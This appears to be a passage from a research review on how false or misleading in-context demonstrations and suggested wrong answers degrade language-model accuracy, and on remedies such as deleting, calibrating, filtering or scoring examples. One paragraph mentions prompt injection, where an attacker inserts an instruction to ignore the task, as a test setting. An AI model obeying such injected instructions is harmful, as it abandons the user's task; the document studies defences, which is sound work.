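Other tests of capable models use wrong answers to the same question rather than false demonstrations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems about geometric shapes. Accuracy fell by 39% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the conversation contained wrong answers attributed to the model itself. All three models became less accurate, including Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning before it answered. That is a small allowance, so longer reasoning might still help.

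Seven smaller open models showed the same copying on difficult science questions with four options. After the conversation had repeated a wrong answer ten times, 75 to 99% of the models' errors matched it, compared with the third expected if they picked wrong options at random. Nam and colleagues also found that accuracy on a question without the wrong answer in context hardly predicted accuracy with it. Knowing the right answer therefore gave models little protection, so interventions may be able to recover answers that the models already know.

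Errors can also occur in the reasoning. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gave models worked examples with false reasoning steps or false final answers. Four or five examples made little difference, but 40 roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of date questions. A test with few examples can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Irrelevant text is much less harmful. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding context unrelated to the task lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points without reasoning and by at most 0.6 points with it. Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change in both directions. Still, the contrast with FakeContext-Bench suggests that large models ignore irrelevant text better than they reject a consistent false rule.

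### Internal interventions remain untested at this scale

Researchers have tested internal interventions against false demonstrations only on open-weight models that are small by current standards. The largest was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues, who found some transfer of heads between two rule-learning tasks, used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Studies of steering and layer contrast have used larger models, but they address other kinds of error.

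Li and colleagues tried an internal intervention only on the untuned Qwen3-4B. They looked for late-layer MLP neurons that became more active when the prompt contained demonstrations and that favoured the false answer. On 209 theories not used in the search, they replaced these neurons' values with those from a prompt without demonstrations.

Replacing the top 50 neurons moved the margin between the right and false answers by 0.069 towards the right one. If the margin is a difference in logits, this raises the odds of the right answer by about 7%, too little to change most answers. Like Liu's patching, the method also needs a second run on a cleaner prompt, and a user could take the answer from that run instead.

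Several of the large models tested on FakeContext-Bench have open weights, so someone could test head removal or early exit on them. The OpenAI and Google models tested there are available only through an interface, so outside users can apply only remedies that work on the prompt or the output.

### Leaving the demonstrations out

An internal method is worthwhile only if it does better than deleting the demonstrations, which takes almost no effort. A large gain over the full model can be misleading here. Given the numbers of classes in Halawi and colleagues' 14 datasets, guessing would score about 37% on average. GPT-J scored 37.4% with permuted labels and 47.7% with early exit, so early exit raised its accuracy from chance to about 11 points above chance.

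Halawi and colleagues plot accuracy without demonstrations, but in the text they compare it with early exit only for prompt injection, where an attacker inserts an instruction to ignore the task. In that setting, exiting GPT-NeoX at layer 20 beat the full model on eight tasks but beat the model without demonstrations on only some of them. This is weak support for choosing early exit over deleting the demonstrations.

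Deleting correct demonstrations hurts performance. Krishna Kumar found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% over eight tasks without demonstrations and 79.3% with eight correct ones. Much of this difference comes from QQP, where the model does very badly without examples. On the other seven tasks, deletion would lower the average by about 6 points, which a user who suspects that many labels are wrong could reasonably accept.

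### Warnings, calibration and a correct last example

A warning is just as easy to add, but its effect varies widely. Telling a model to use its own knowledge helped in Jeripity Venkata's tests of recent models but often backfired with the older models that Jin and colleagues tested. Both studies used false statements, so they don't show how well a warning works against false demonstrations.

A simpler calibration method uses an empty input such as "N/A" instead of medians over a whole dataset. It records the probability of each label for the empty input, then divides the label probabilities for the real input by these values. Liu found that this raised Pythia-1B's accuracy on the dog-and-cat task from 0% to 60% when every demonstration had the same wrong label. Liu treats the remaining 40 points as an error that calibration can't correct.

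However, the same model scored only 56% with balanced labels, so 60% is about its normal level. Calibration also lowers the score of "cat" on every input, which can raise accuracy but not lower it when every test input is a dog. Of two other tasks, calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on one and left it at 0% on the other.

Calibration alone can't correct the errors caused by permuted labels, because the wrong label they make more likely depends on the input. Halawi and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy throughout, and GPT-J's 28-point gap still remained.

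Liu found that correcting the label of one of the eight examples raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when that example came last, but had no effect when it came first. Liu suggests adding a correct example with a different label to the end of any prompt.

The test can't show whether the intervention repairs the model's judgement, because the last label and every right answer were "dog", so a model that repeated the most recent label would also score 100%. The intervention also requires the user to have at least one trusted example. With permuted labels, one correct example would have to outweigh many that consistently support the false rule.

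### Filtering out suspect examples

If only some labels are wrong, a user can try to find and delete the mislabelled examples. This is attractive because, in Bodner's experiments, a mislabelled example did much more harm than a missing one. One way is to have the model label each example without demonstrations, then delete those where its answer differs from the given label.

Suppose 30% of the labels in a two-class pool are wrong, and the model is equally accurate on the correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs. If its accuracy without demonstrations is $a$, the share of correct labels among the examples that remain is

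$$\frac{0.7\,a}{0.7\,a + 0.3\,(1-a)}.$$

At the 90.4% accuracy Krishna Kumar reports on SST-2, filtering examples by the model's own answers would raise the share with correct labels from 70% to 96%. At the 40.6% reported on QQP, it would lower the share to 61%. The filter therefore fails on the same tasks as deletion, those where the model needs its examples most. A person or a better model could check the labels instead.

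### Correct examples that do harm

Even a perfect check of the labels would not guarantee useful demonstrations. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. For example, changing "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" makes the review negative instead of positive.

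Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% on SST-2 with 32 unedited demonstrations and 56.9% with 32 edited ones. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. The scores of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. Replacing the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", did much less harm, so the drop wasn't just due to a lack of useful examples.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited reviews make reversal look like part of the task, so the model applies it to ordinary reviews too. Copying heads could also contribute, though the researchers did not test this. A head that matches texts by their wording might connect a new review containing "wonderful" to the edited one and promote its label, "negative", which is correct for the edited review but would be wrong for the new one.

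On harder tasks, even unedited examples can lower scores. On the hardest logic problems tested, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% without examples, 85.9% with eight unedited ones, and 84.6% with eight that contained distracting facts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0%, 57.8% and 51.9% in the same three conditions, so unedited examples helped it, but distracting facts removed the benefit.

The order of the examples also matters, but not always in the way one would expect from Liu's advice. The table shows percent accuracy on SST-2 when 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited and the eight unedited ones came first, last, or in random positions.

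| Model | Unedited first | Unedited last | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.6 | 81.1 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 83.4 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.4 | 89.8 | 95.0 |

Two of the three models did better with the unedited examples at the start, furthest from the new review, so placing the best example last is not a safe general rule.

Qiu and colleagues propose judging a demonstration by its effect on the model's errors. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations, the utility of example $i$ is

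$$\text{utility}_i = \text{error}(D\text{ without }i) - \text{error}(D).$$

If adding an example lowers the error rate from 12% to 10%, the example has a utility of 2 points. A negative utility means the example does harm, even if its label is correct. Measuring utility requires trusted test questions similar to those users will ask, because the same example can help on one kind of input and hurt on another. Removing examples one at a time can miss a problem they share. If all 32 demonstrations contain misleading negations, removing any one leaves 31 with the same pattern, so each may appear harmless.
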